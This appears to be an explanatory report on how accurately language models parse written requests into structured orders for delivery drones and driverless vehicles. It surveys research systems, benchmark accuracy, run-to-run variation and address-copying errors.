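# Reliability of language models that turn free-text requests into commands for drones and autonomous vehicles

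## How a written request becomes a vehicle command

A language model can turn a typed or spoken request in ordinary words into an order that a drone or driverless vehicle carries out. The model is a program that learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it can continue a customer's message with a filled-in form as easily as with a reply. Without the model, the customer has to fill in the form by picking a destination from a list or map, typing a weight and choosing a time. The model removes that work but adds a step at which the order can come to differ from the request.

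Take a customer of a drone delivery service who types: "Pick up the 3 kg box at node 7 and bring it to node 14 before 5 pm." The service flies between 36 stations, numbered 1 to 36, and each number is a node identifier, the code that names one station in the network. The language model that reads the sentence acts as a parser. It fills in an order and has no part in planning or flying. Its output is a structured order, a record that other software can read:

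```
{
  "order_id": 1,
  "pickup_node": 7,
  "destination_node": 14,
  "payload_kg": 3,
  "latest_arrival": "17:00"
}
```

Each line is a field. A schema formally describes which fields an order has and what type of value each may hold. For this order, it might require a whole number from 1 to 36 for both nodes and a positive number for the payload (what the vehicle carries and how much that weighs). The last field is the end of a time window, which is the period when the vehicle may make a stop. The customer gave no earliest time. The customer also didn't name a day, so the developer has to decide whether 5 pm means today.

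From here on, conventional software takes over.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The customer's sentence, the developer's instructions, the schema | The structured order above |
| Planner | The order, the map of stations, the state of the fleet, the weather | A drone that can lift 3 kg and a route from node 7 to node 14 |
| Vehicle controller | The route, as a series of points to fly through | Commands to motors and control surfaces, many times a second |
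| Delivery | The box at node 7 | The box at node 14, and a flight log |

The planner is the software that uses the structured order to choose the vehicle and the route. Neither the planner nor any later step receives the customer's sentence. If the customer had written a street address, the chain would need one more step, geocoding, which turns an address or place name into map coordinates.

Suppose the parser writes station 4 where the customer wrote 14. Station 4 exists, a drone can reach it, and the order has the right form. The 4 is a plausible wrong value, meaning one that passes every format and range check but isn't what the user meant. A deterministic check, which is a test in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same order, would reject a delivery to a nonexistent station 41 but accept this one. Catching the error requires information from outside the order, most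 obviously from the customer. The system can ask a clarification question when a field is missing or ambiguous, or it can use a read-back, which repeats the order as understood so that the customer can correct it.

### Two systems that use the model as a parser

Wassim, Mohamed and Hamdi (2024), in *LLM-DaaS*, built such a chain for a simulated delivery network. (DaaS stands for drone-as-a-service, the sale of drone flights on demand.) They first generated 5,000 structured orders, each with a request number, start node, destination node and payload, and then had ChatGPT write a conversational customer message for each. In one published pair, an order for 3 kg from node 7 to node 14 is matched with a message from someone sending a package from home to work. They fine-tuned several small existing models, training them further on 4,000 of the pairs, and tested them on the other 1,000.

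The finished parser passes its record directly to the software that selects a drone. That software compares drones by battery charge and health, payload capacity, speed and range. If no single drone suits a long trip, it can assemble a relay in which drones exchange the package at intermediate stations. It plans the route with two standard shortest-path methods, Dijkstra's algorithm and A\*. Dijkstra's algorithm works outwards from the start, always extending the shortest route found so far. A\* adds an estimate of the remaining distance, here the straight line to the destination, to guide the search towards it. The software then uses stored weather data to adjust the drone's speed and can add a detour if the weather requires one.

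Conventional planners can also have faults. On one test route, Wassim and colleagues report 113.91 km in 1 hour 51 minutes with A\*, and 119.08 km in 1 hour 57 minutes with Dijkstra's algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight on any network whose links have no negative weights. Since the A\* route was both shorter and faster, either the program was minimising something other than distance or time, the two runs differed in some other way, or the code had a mistake in it.

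The more serious gap for the customer with the 3 kg box is that the LLM-DaaS record has no field for time. The paper lists delivery time among the things the model extracts, but the orders that Wassim and colleagues print contain only the four fields above. A parser of this design could correctly return nodes 7 and 14 and a weight of 3 kg, but lose the 5 pm deadline before the planner started. The customers in the data also write node numbers, which few real customers would know.

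*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes NELV, a system that serves pilots rather than customers and uses much bigger aircraft. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) The demonstration platform is the Windracers ULTRA, a fixed-wing aircraft with a maximum take-off mass of 510 kg that can carry 150 kg of cargo. Here too, the language model only parses the request. Yuan and colleagues judged that general-purpose models couldn't plan flights because they lacked training on drone planning data, so they left the rest of the work to established algorithms.

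The type of mission determines which fields the parser fills in. A short patrol has a starting point, a target, a range in metres and a number of aircraft. When a pilot asks to check all forests near Purdue University within 5 km, the parser returns "Purdue University", "forests", 5000 and 1. The 1 is a default, used because the pilot didn't say how many aircraft to send. The pilot can correct it by adding "I have 5 UAVs for the mission", which changes only the last field. A map service then looks up the forests and their coordinates.

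The order now goes through three pieces of conventional software. The route planner decides which places the aircraft visits and in what sequence. Writing a route as a list of places $v_1, \dots, v_N$, it looks for the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\Big(\alpha\,L(v_i,v_{i+1})-(1-\alpha)\,R(v_{i+1})\Big)$$

where $L$ is the cost of flying from one place to the next (fuel, wind, traffic), $R$ is the value of visiting a place, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The route must also complete the mission and stay within a set of limits. A deadline such as 5 pm would enter as one of those limits, provided that the parser had a field in which to put it.

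The path planner then fills in waypoints between the stops, each with a longitude, latitude and altitude. It starts from a random population of candidate paths and moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best path in the whole population so far. The planner penalises candidates far more for entering restricted airspace or turning too sharply than for taking a detour. Finally, the control platform adds take-off and landing patterns that fit the runways and produces the trajectory the aircraft flies, while a safety pilot watches and can intervene.

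In the three demonstration missions, the model took between 0.13 and 0.16 seconds and the whole process from text to trajectory took at most 2.24 seconds, so speed is evidently not the obstacle. The pilot sees the result of each stage and has to press separate buttons to plan the route, plan the path and upload it. LLM-DaaS has no such stops between message and drone. A pilot looking at a map can see that a route goes to the wrong town, but a customer who has sent a message sees nothing until the drone arrives or fails to arrive.

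Yuan and colleagues place NELV on a scale of five levels of automation:

1. The model is a parser and returns the start, the end and the places to visit.
2. The model also chooses the route, that is, the sequence of places.
3. The model also sets the path, with waypoints and altitudes.
4. The model produces the whole trajectory, including take-off and landing patterns, and only a safety pilot remains above it.
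5. The model conducts the flight by itself through the aircraft's software interfaces, deals with surprises such as a bird strike, and calls for a human when it needs one.

NELV is at Level 1, and the paper openly describes the resulting limits. The parser can extract only what the developer listed in advance. A pilot who writes "this is an urgent medicine delivery" gets the same route as one who does not, because the parser has no field for urgency. A request to arrive before the airport closes can work, but only because the parser copies "airport closing" as a label and the route planner later looks up its meaning.

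### Models that command the flight itself

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) write in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* that most earlier systems use the model as a parser, have it write code that other software runs, or build an agent around it for one type of mission. Their system, DroneServer, lets the model command the flight and is not limited to one type of mission. It gives the model 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a point. A program on the ground sends the model the request and the list of functions, executes the function call the model outputs, returns the result, and repeats this until the model marks the mission as finished.

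For the 3 kg box, a parser would produce its five fields once and have no further role. Under DroneServer's scheme, the model would call for take-off, read the result, send the drone to station 7, read the result, and continue this way to station 14. The autopilot on board still keeps the aircraft stable, but the model generates every step and could get any of them wrong. It could also make errors that a parser cannot, such as leaving a waiting point too early. However, the model can react to what the aircraft reports, which a parser cannot do once the order has been sent.

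Ramos Silva and Burke treat the model as an untrustworthy commander and put their safeguards in code that it cannot alter. One safeguard is a geofence, a software-enforced boundary that the vehicle may not cross. In aviation, this general pattern is called run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor limits what a complex component can do when nobody can prove that component safe.

The two kinds of design overlap somewhat. DroneServer also has a mode in which the model sends a complete flight plan in a single call and the server carries it out, even if the link to the model fails. This is close to parsing, except that the model writes the plan as well as the order. Eight of the eleven models in the main simulated tests passed at least 90% of six routine missions on one common autopilot, which suggests that NELV's cautious design was based on a slightly low estimate of model ability,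 at least for simple flights.

### Why the same text can give different orders

In both kinds of design, the same sentence can produce different outputs on different runs. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or smaller, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Many systems then draw the next token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, call this the clearest source of variation within the model and trace how a single different token can lead to a different action. A developer can turn off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Computers round the results of additions, the rounding depends on the order of adding, and on a busy server that order depends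 on how many requests are being processed together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so other people's traffic can in principle change a customer's order. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect and found it negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A plainly stated "node 14" should therefore nearly always produce the same output, while "the box is three or four kilos" may not. Providers may also replace the model without notice while keeping its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, and a parser that receives earlier messages or search results along with the request gets different input each time.

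A repeatable parser can still be wrong, because a model that misinterprets a certain phrasing with high confidence will return the same wrong node every time.

### How common command parsing is

In *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, Chen, Que and colleagues (2025) counted the tasks that developers and researchers use language models for in drone systems. They searched 1,509 GitHub projects and kept the 56 that combined a drone with a language model and were working implementations or prototypes. Command parsing, which they define as converting a user's words into a structured task, appeared in 51.79% of these projects and in 33.78% of 74 research papers.

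Generating control logic or low-level flight commands was more common than parsing, and occurred in 71.43% of the projects. A project can count under several headings, so many probably do both. The figures do not separate a careful parser with a fixed schema from a hobby project that sends model output directly to an autopilot, but they do show that both uses are more common among people who build things than among people who write papers.

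Public code gives little evidence about service with real customers. The survey in the same study is more useful here, though it is small. Of the 52 developers who answered, from 15 countries, 21 (40.4%) had started a project that combined language models with drones, and 4 of those 21 (19.05%) had fully deployed one. These figures cover any use of a language model, not just command parsing. Among those who had never started a project, the most common reason (54.8%) was that existing technology already did the job. The developers rated the maturity of command parsing at 2.89 on average, on a scale from 1 (completely immature) to 5 (very mature). This was among the higher ratings, but no task reached the neutral point of 3.

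Chen and colleagues sent invitations to 802 contributors to drone projects and got 55 replies, so the percentages could easily be quite inaccurate. But the low rate of deployment fits the rest of the evidence. LLM-DaaS is a simulation, NELV is a research demonstration, and neither takes orders from the public.

### Where words set a destination today

Tesla runs a driverless taxi service in which riders set the destination in an app, and it also sells cars in which people can set the destination by speaking.

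In Tesla's taxi service, passengers set their destination in the Robotaxi app. According to the *Cybercab Rider Guide* (September 2026), which covers a two-seat vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, they enter a destination within the displayed service area, review the fare and waiting time, and confirm. They can change the destination in the app during the ride. Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi* gives the same procedure. The vehicle's touchscreen starts the ride and can request a stop, but the *Rider Guide* gives no way to set a destination by talking to the car. A month later, Wilson (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi* that both the Cybercab and the Robotaxi had gained an assistant called Grok @bot for tasks during the ride. The app remains the documented way to set the destination.

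Privately owned Teslas have long accepted spoken destinations in a limited form. The *Maps and Navigation* section of Tesla's owner's manual lists voice commands for navigating to an address, landmark or business. Grok, a language model from xAI, arrived in the cars in July 2025 only as a conversation partner, and Tesla's *Grok* page from that period states that it "does not issue commands to your vehicle". Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025) explains that with the December 2025 software, a driver can tell Grok where to go and add, remove or reorder stops. If the driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is on, the car then drives there. Gizmodo's *Tesla’s Holiday Update Lets You Put Grok in Charge* (2025) describes a company video in which a man asks for a tour of San Francisco with stops at the Ferry Building and Pier 39. Electrek (2026)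 reported that by July 2026 Grok could also make phone calls, play music and adjust the climate control.

A language model already turns ordinary speech into a destination for a car that steers itself on public roads, but a driver sits in the seat, can see the destination on the screen and is responsible for supervising the car. For its driverless vehicle, where nobody on board could take the wheel after a misheard address, Tesla still instructs riders to use the app. Tesla does not say on its pages whether it planned this for safety or simply built the app first, and its practice does not show what Waymo, Zoox or the drone delivery firms do.

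The next step would let speech direct the driving more closely. In July 2026, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company was "working on" spoken control of Full Self-Driving. He was replying to an owner who wanted to tell the car which driveway to enter. The feature had no release date then. A driveway is harder to get right than a street address because "that house there" isn't in any list of destinations.

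## How often models fill in the fields correctly

A parser can fail by returning something that no planner could use, such as a record with no destination, or by returning a well-formed order with a wrong value in it. Testers usually report these failures separately. Validity is the share of outputs that a program can read and that fit the schema. Accuracy is the share of field values that match what the user asked for. In published tests, validity is often above 99%, while accuracy is usually much lower.

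### The NELV parser test

Yuan and colleagues tested NELV's parser separately from the rest of the chain. Collections of dialogue between people and drones are scarce, and they used the public Schema-Guided Dialogue benchmark as a substitute. According to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026), its developers built it for virtual assistants that must handle a large and changing set of services, such as restaurant booking. Each conversation comes with a schema that lists the service's fields.

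The test used 300 of these dialogues, with 3,391 user turns and 10,921 field values. At every user turn, the model received the schema and the conversation so far, and had to return the values the user had specified. Yuan and colleagues report accuracy for 2,805 locations, 2,626 times and 1,227 names, three kinds of field that a drone mission might also have. They ran eight models, each on a single graphics processor, and always took the most probable token. In the table, a number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters (the values adjusted in training), and all other figures are percentages.

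| Model | Locations | Times | Names | Average | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 74.3 | 64.1 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 83.4 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 78.1 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.4 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 80.6 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.7 | 80.4 | 69.5 | 81.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 | 85.0 | 80.4 | 86.5 | 99.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 80.7 | 67.4 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 90.1 |
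| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 89.1 | 78.0 | 48.7 | 77.2 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.1 | 76.0 | 67.7 | 79.6 | 92.2 |

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, returned a valid record 99.9% of the time but got almost one in ten locations, about one in seven time values and one in five names wrong. Gemma-4-E4B-it produced valid records just as often but got more than half of the names wrong. Validity is a poor measure of accuracy. A keyword matcher, one of the three conventional programs in the comparison, scored 100% on validity but recovered no correct values. The strongest of the three, which looks up words in a list of values from the training data, averaged 41.1% on getting values right. Every language model beat it by at least 28.6 percentage points, so there is a strong case for using a language model here despite the high error rates.

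Larger Qwen models did better on average, but not on names. The 2B model scored higher on names than the 27B one, though the difference is within the margin of error. The drop from 84.2% at 2B to 69.5% at 9B exceeds the margin of error, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain it. The larger models may have tidied up names in ways that no longer matched the reference answer, but this is only a guess.

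These percentages do not carry over directly to a delivery service. None of the reported fields is a payload weight or a station number, so there are no accuracy figures for two of the details that matter most for the 3 kg box. The dialogues are crowd-sourced conversations about bookings and similar services, not messages from customers with a parcel. They have about eleven user turns each, and the assistant asks for missing details and confirms values along the way. A one-message order is shorter and probably easier to interpret, but the parser has no chance to ask for missing details or confirm values.

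The scores also depend on how values are counted. *TRACER* (2026), which uses the same benchmark to study failing dialogues, explains that the annotations are cumulative, so a value from an early turn stays in the record for later ones. One misheard city can therefore count as several errors, and one easy value can count as several successes. The margins of error are consistent with this repeated counting. Yuan and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of ±1.9 points for Qwen3.5-27B on locations, whereas 2,805 independent values would give about ±1.1.

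The same paper also reports a much more favorable figure, a mission success rate above 97%, but it measures planning. Yuan and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of airports in Indiana and 1,000 across the continental United States, and counted how often the software produced a flyable plan between them. The results cover the route, path and trajectory, but not whether the parser picked the right airports. All 26 failures in Indiana were paths that entered restricted airspace. Of the 23 failures across the continental United States, 17 had the same cause, and the rest involved turns too sharp for the aircraft or, in one case, running out of fuel.

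The planner reports such violations, so a pilot can correct the plan before take-off. It cannot report a wrong airport, and a legal path to the wrong airport would count as a success. As a rough illustration, if the parser got each of the two airports right 90.5% of the time, the 97.4% success rate in Indiana would fall to about 80%.

### From single fields to whole orders

The customer with the 3 kg box needs every field to be right. Researchers who study dialogue systems have a measure for this, joint goal accuracy, which *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) uses to test models on conversations with several users. A turn counts as correct only if all its values match:

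$$\text{JGA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\widehat{DS}_t=DS_t\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of turns, $\widehat{DS}_t$ is the full set of values the model returned at turn $t$, $DS_t$ is the correct set, and the bracket counts 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Yuan and colleagues give accuracy only by kind of field, so the rate for whole orders has to come from arithmetic. If errors in different fields are independent, the probability that an order is fully correct is the product of the separate accuracies. For a pickup, a destination and a latest arrival time at the rates of Qwen3.5-27B, this gives

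$$0.905\times0.905\times0.850\approx0.70$$

or about 30 orders in 100 with at least one wrong field.

The assumption that errors are independent is probably false, since a badly written message is likely to cause errors in several fields at once. Even so, the share of fully correct orders must lie between 66% and 85%. It would be 85% if the errors overlapped as much as possible, because they would all fall in the same 15% of orders. It would be 66% if they never overlapped, because the error rates (9.5%, 9.5% and 15%) would add up to 34%. Even 85% would be unacceptable for a service that sends out drones without further checks.

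Errors compound in the same way for much better parsers. If a parser fills in each of four fields correctly 99% of the time, it gets the whole order right with probability $0.99^4\approx0.9606$, which means 394 wrong orders in 10,000. To get only 10 orders wrong in 10,000, it would have to fill in each field correctly about 99.975% of the time.

This also means that a developer can reduce errors by having the model fill in fewer fields. If the pickup point comes from the customer's account instead of the message, the model has three fields left to fill in, and the number of wrong orders falls from 394 to 297.

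### What a score of 0.9977 means

In 2024, Wassim and colleagues tested four small fine-tuned models for LLM-DaaS on 1,000 delivery requests, with results that look far better than those for NELV. They concluded that the models convert free text into orders with near-perfect accuracy, but they based this on G-Eval scores rather than accuracy rates. In G-Eval, a second language model receives a written criterion and the output to be marked, reasons through the comparison in steps, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

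Wassim and colleagues report scores of 0.9977 for both Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 and 0.9887 for Qwen-2.5. Their appendix, which prints two test cases for each model, lists these numbers as scores on single cases. Phi-3.5 scored 0.9977 on test case 2, and Qwen-2.5 scored 0.9887 on test case 11. Llama 3.2, which they call the best model, has scores of 0.831 and 0.845 in its own table, so its 0.9977 may be a copying error. The paper doesn't give an average over the 1,000 requests. It also doesn't give the number of orders in which both nodes and the weight were right, which a delivery company would want to know.

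The judge's explanations also show that its scores don't closely match the correctness of the fields. Phi-3.5 received 0.96 for an order that the judge described as containing all the required data without contradictions, while Llama 3.2 received 0.831 for one in which the judge found both node numbers and the weight. Qwen-2.5 lost points on an order with three correct fields because it left out the customer's request to have the drone's battery checked, although the record has no field for that. None of the printed outputs from the fine-tuned models contains a wrong node, so they don't show how the judge would score an otherwise correct order with node 4 in place of 14, but it might well give that order a high score.

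Much of the improvement from fine-tuning probably comes from learning the output format, which a developer can now get from most models by supplying a schema. Before fine-tuning, the reported scores were between 0.13 and 0.32, and the judge's comments suggest that the models were often replying to the customer in prose instead of filling in a record.

The test requests were also easy. ChatGPT had written them from finished records, so they normally contained the correct values in plain digits, and the training messages came from the same process. One target field, the request number, doesn't appear in the sample messages, so no parser could extract it, and ordinary code should assign it.

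Exact match per field avoids most of these difficulties. The tester converts the model's value and the correct value to the same format, so that "5 pm" and "17:00" agree, and counts the field as right only if the two are then identical. This gives the same result each time and shows which field went wrong. It also fits how the planner uses values, since stations 4 and 14 are different places and partial credit for one correct digit would make no sense. However, exact match also counts harmless differences in free text as errors.

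### Air-traffic instructions, written and spoken

*Structured Command Extraction from ATC Communications Using Open and Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Mekerishvili, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how large that drawback can be in air-traffic control. The study used language models to turn 496 controller utterances from a Dutch air-traffic simulator into records. Each record holds the aircraft's callsign and, for every instruction, the command, value, unit, qualifier and condition. The main model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

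They scored the records with the F1 measure, which penalises both missing and invented values:

$$F1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of correct values, $FP$ is the number of values the model returned that were not in the reference answer, and $FN$ is the number of values in the reference answer that the model did not return. A wrong value counts toward both $FP$ and $FN$. Mekerishvili and colleagues first required exact matches, then checked a subset of results by hand and accepted differences that did not change the meaning, such as "Climb" for "Climb to" or 128.4 for 128.400.

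| Source of the text | F1, exact match | F1, marked by hand for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Speech recognition tuned to air traffic | 0.81 | 0.86 |

On the human transcripts, harmless differences accounted for nearly half of the apparent shortfall. But air-traffic commands have more free wording than delivery orders, whose node numbers, weights and times have few harmless variants once they are in a common format.

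Speech recognition errors reduced accuracy more than the language model's errors on clean text. The tuned speech recognizer got 14.6% of words wrong, and an untuned one got 34.8% wrong. With the untuned recognizer, the exact-match F1 score fell to 0.70. Mekerishvili and colleagues note that their simulator recordings are cleaner than real radio traffic, so these figures are probably optimistic for operational use. A delivery service that accepts spoken requests would have a similar problem, though its customers would at least be speaking into a phone rather than over a radio.

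Accuracy varied widely by field. Under exact match on human transcripts, units scored 0.96, callsigns and values 0.94, and commands 0.88, but qualifiers scored 0.69 and conditions only 0.38. Marking by hand raised the score for conditions to 0.62. The data contained only 17 conditions, so neither score is precise, but it is plausible that conditions are harder to fill in correctly, because a condition is longer than a number and people can phrase it in many ways.

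The few remaining errors in clean text included plausible but wrong values. The model turned "KLM one triple nine" into KLM139 instead of KLM1999, and a radio frequency of 123.705 into 123.770.

Two fairly easy measures helped. Providing a list of the callsigns expected nearby raised the F1 score by 0.05 to 0.07. Fine-tuning on about 350 examples raised the F1 score of a much smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, from 0.70 to 0.81. That was still well below the score of the untuned Llama 3.3. A delivery company could take similar measures, since it knows its stations and can collect corrected orders.

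### Results from 2026

The closest recent test to filling in a delivery order uses office e-mail. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) had GPT-4o invent 995 records, such as sick-leave notices and requests to borrow equipment, and write a message for each. They removed or corrected mismatches by hand, then tested how well 22 open models and GPT-4o itself could recover the records from the messages. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B tied for the best scores, with an F1 of 0.96 for the fields but only 52% of records fully correct.

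Compounding accounts for only part of the gap between these numbers. The records have about 6.4 values on average, and $0.96^{6.4}$ is about 0.77, not 0.52. Most of the rest probably comes from the scoring. The F1 measure that Tenckhoff and colleagues use gives partial credit for nearly correct text, and a quarter of the score is for including the right field names. If errors are independent, a rate of 52% for whole records corresponds to a strict accuracy of about 90% per field. The gap is largest for the smaller of the two Phi-3 models, which scored 0.95 on F1 but 0.01 on the paper's score for whole records. That score multiplies the share of fully correct records by the share of outputs that did not fail outright, and the Phi-3 family failed often with this prompt.

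Missing fields rarely caused the errors. Of the 473 records that GPT-4o got wrong, none lacked a field name and 96.4% had at least one wrong value. Some of those values may be harmless rewordings, since the test for a fully correct record allows no deviation.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its text portion has 5,000 records, each with a passage, a question and a schema for the answer.

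| Model | Valid outputs (%) | Values exactly right (%) | Records fully right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4 | 81.1 | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 | 80.9 | 45.9 |

Read carelessly, this table would imply that the leading models of early 2026 get one field in six wrong. The task is much harder than reading a delivery order, though, and the marking is severe. The questions require the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. An answer of "United States" where the key has "American" scores zero. One sample schema even includes a field for the model's reasoning, and two correct explanations would almost never have identical wording. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and they estimate that about 3% of the reference answers for text contained errors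 before correction. (They work for the company behind one of the models in the test, but it finished fifth on text, which doesn't suggest that they favoured it.)

The small difference between generations does carry over. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4.1 by less than two points on exact values, despite being far better at reasoning. Strict marking may have limited how far the scores could differ, which would explain part of the small gap, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model that does well at mathematics will copy fields more accurately. Having the provider enforce the schema also helped little. In a trial with three models on meeting transcripts, it changed the accuracy of values by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

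Results on long documents look worse still. In *ExtractBench* (2026), where one schema has 369 fields, the best model passed only 6.9%. A customer's two-line message with five fields is much simpler, and a strong current model very probably reads "node 14" and "3 kg" correctly far more often than any percentage in this section suggests. But none of these studies measured that on real delivery requests, and the 99% in the arithmetic above is an assumption.

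### The same request, ten times

All these figures are averages, which conceal whether a parser fails on the same requests every time or on different ones from run to run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure for the difference. The tester runs each task several times and notes $s_t$, the share of runs in which task $t$ succeeded. The measure is an average over all $T$ tasks, and one way to write it is

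$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big[1-4\,s_t(1-s_t)\big]$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1 to the consistency score, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Suppose parser A gets each request right in nine runs out of ten, while parser B is always right on 90% of requests and always wrong on the other 10%. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but A has a consistency of 0.64 and B has a consistency of 1. Running each request twice and comparing the commands would expose many of A's errors but none of B's, although B's developer could find the failing requests in testing and address them.

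Rabanser and colleagues applied this measure and eleven others to 15 models working as agents that carry out tasks through software tools. Reliability improved much less than accuracy did over 24 months of model releases.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, studied the values that models fill in for a tool's arguments when they use the tool. This is much the same job as filling in the fields of an order. Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all variation came from the models.

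The models mostly called the same tools in the same order across runs, with an average agreement of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments agreed less, at 0.69. Their agreement was 0.52 on deliberately vague requests and 0.72 on clear ones. The argument score somewhat exaggerates the variation because it divides the number of arguments two calls share by the number of distinct arguments across both. Two calls with four arguments each that differ in just one score 3 out of 5, or 0.6. A step at which two runs used different tools scores zero.

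Variation in arguments was not significantly associated with failure in these tasks. Yagubyan calls it benign, which is reasonable for office work because a model can word a search for a contact in several ways and find the same person. That reasoning doesn't apply to a delivery order, where a destination that changes between runs must be wrong at least once. However, Yagubyan tested older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and left the temperature at 1.0, which allows plenty of random variation. A parser with a lower temperature and only short, typed fields to fill in should vary less, though the effect of vague wording is the part most likely to persist.

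### How many tests are enough

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 realistic requests through a parser and finds no errors. If the true error rate per order is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Rates for which this chance is below 5% can reasonably be ruled out, and solving

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05$$

gives a $p$ of about 0.003. The clean test is therefore still compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, which is 30 wrong orders in every 10,000. Statisticians know the shortcut as the rule of three: after $n$ tests without an error, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. To support a claim of fewer than one wrong order in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a single error. Even two errors in the original thousand would raise the limit from 0.3% to about 0.6%.

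The calculation assumes that the test requests are independent and resemble what customers will send. A thousand messages that one model wrote from one kind of prompt, as in LLM-DaaS, don't meet either condition very well, and adding more of them wouldn't help much. If the model or its instructions change, at least part of the count must also start again, because the earlier successes came from a different parser.

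Error rates on rare kinds of request are even harder to measure. If one customer in a hundred mentions two addresses in one message, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains about ten of that kind. The parser could read all ten correctly and still have an error rate of up to 26% on such messages. A developer who is worried about them has to collect or write several hundred and report the result separately.

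## Wrong addresses, place names and node numbers

The order for the 3 kg box has two fields for places, and an error in either sends the drone somewhere the customer did not choose. Every order in this table has the right format and lists only places that exist.

| What goes wrong | What the customer writes | What the order contains |
|---|---|---|
| A digit changes | "to node 14" | Node 15 |
| Two digits change places | "to node 12" | Node 21 |
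| Pickup and destination swap | "to node 14 from node 7" | Pickup 14, destination 7 |
| An old address stays in the record | "Same again, but to my sister's" | The address from the last order |
| A label leads to the wrong record | "Bring it home" | The flat the customer left last year |
| Two towns share a street name | "12 Church Street" | 12 Church Street in the next town |
| The flat or floor disappears | "Flat 9, 40 Park Road" | 40 Park Road |
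| The model invents a place | "the station by the hospital" | Node 22, which is by a school |

### Copying numbers and addresses

Current models rarely miscopy a short number. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but did much worse on long runs of a single letter, where some copies were far too long and others too short. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures on strings of about 128 tokens or more that used only two symbols, and on lists of 200 to 500 measurements with repeating patterns.

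Wen and colleagues think that models copy partly by position and partly by context. To copy by context, a model finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and outputs whatever followed them. This works well unless two passages share those tokens. Two-digit node numbers are far too short for this to have caused the failures in these tests, but a conversation can easily contain two similar addresses. If a customer asks about 14 Mill Road and then orders a delivery to 14 Mill Lane, a model that has just written "14 Mill" could copy either "Road" or "Lane" next. Neither team tested addresses, so it is unknown how often this happens.

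Results on address parsing are also good, but not as good as they first appear. In *A System for Name and Address Parsing with Large Language Models*, Tarannum, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to split names and addresses into 17 fields, and ordinary code to check the results. The records included standard US addresses, Puerto Rican and international ones, and synthetic records with noise or missing parts. The team reports that 99.8% of rows were exactly right, but also reports 99.3% accuracy for the unit number (the flat or suite). A row can't be right if its unit number is wrong, so at most 99.3% of rows can have been fully correct. If no row had errors in more than one of the 13 fields with published scores, the figure would be about 96%.

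The remaining errors can look like correct data. In one example from *ExtractBench*, the model Lift 9B extracted "2093 Philadelphia Pike" from a document page as "2093 Philadelphia Pkwy". Parkway is more common than Pike in street names, and someone who doesn't know the area would see nothing wrong with the result.

### Names that fit several places, or none

A customer who writes "home" relies on the system to find the right record. In the home-to-work message from Wassim and colleagues, the customer also gives the node numbers, so software could check them against the customer's account and detect a mismatch. Real customers will often give only the label, and then a correct delivery depends on whether the account is up to date and whether the system identifies whose home the customer means. For example, "Send this to Mum and bring the empty box home" involves both Mum's home and the customer's.

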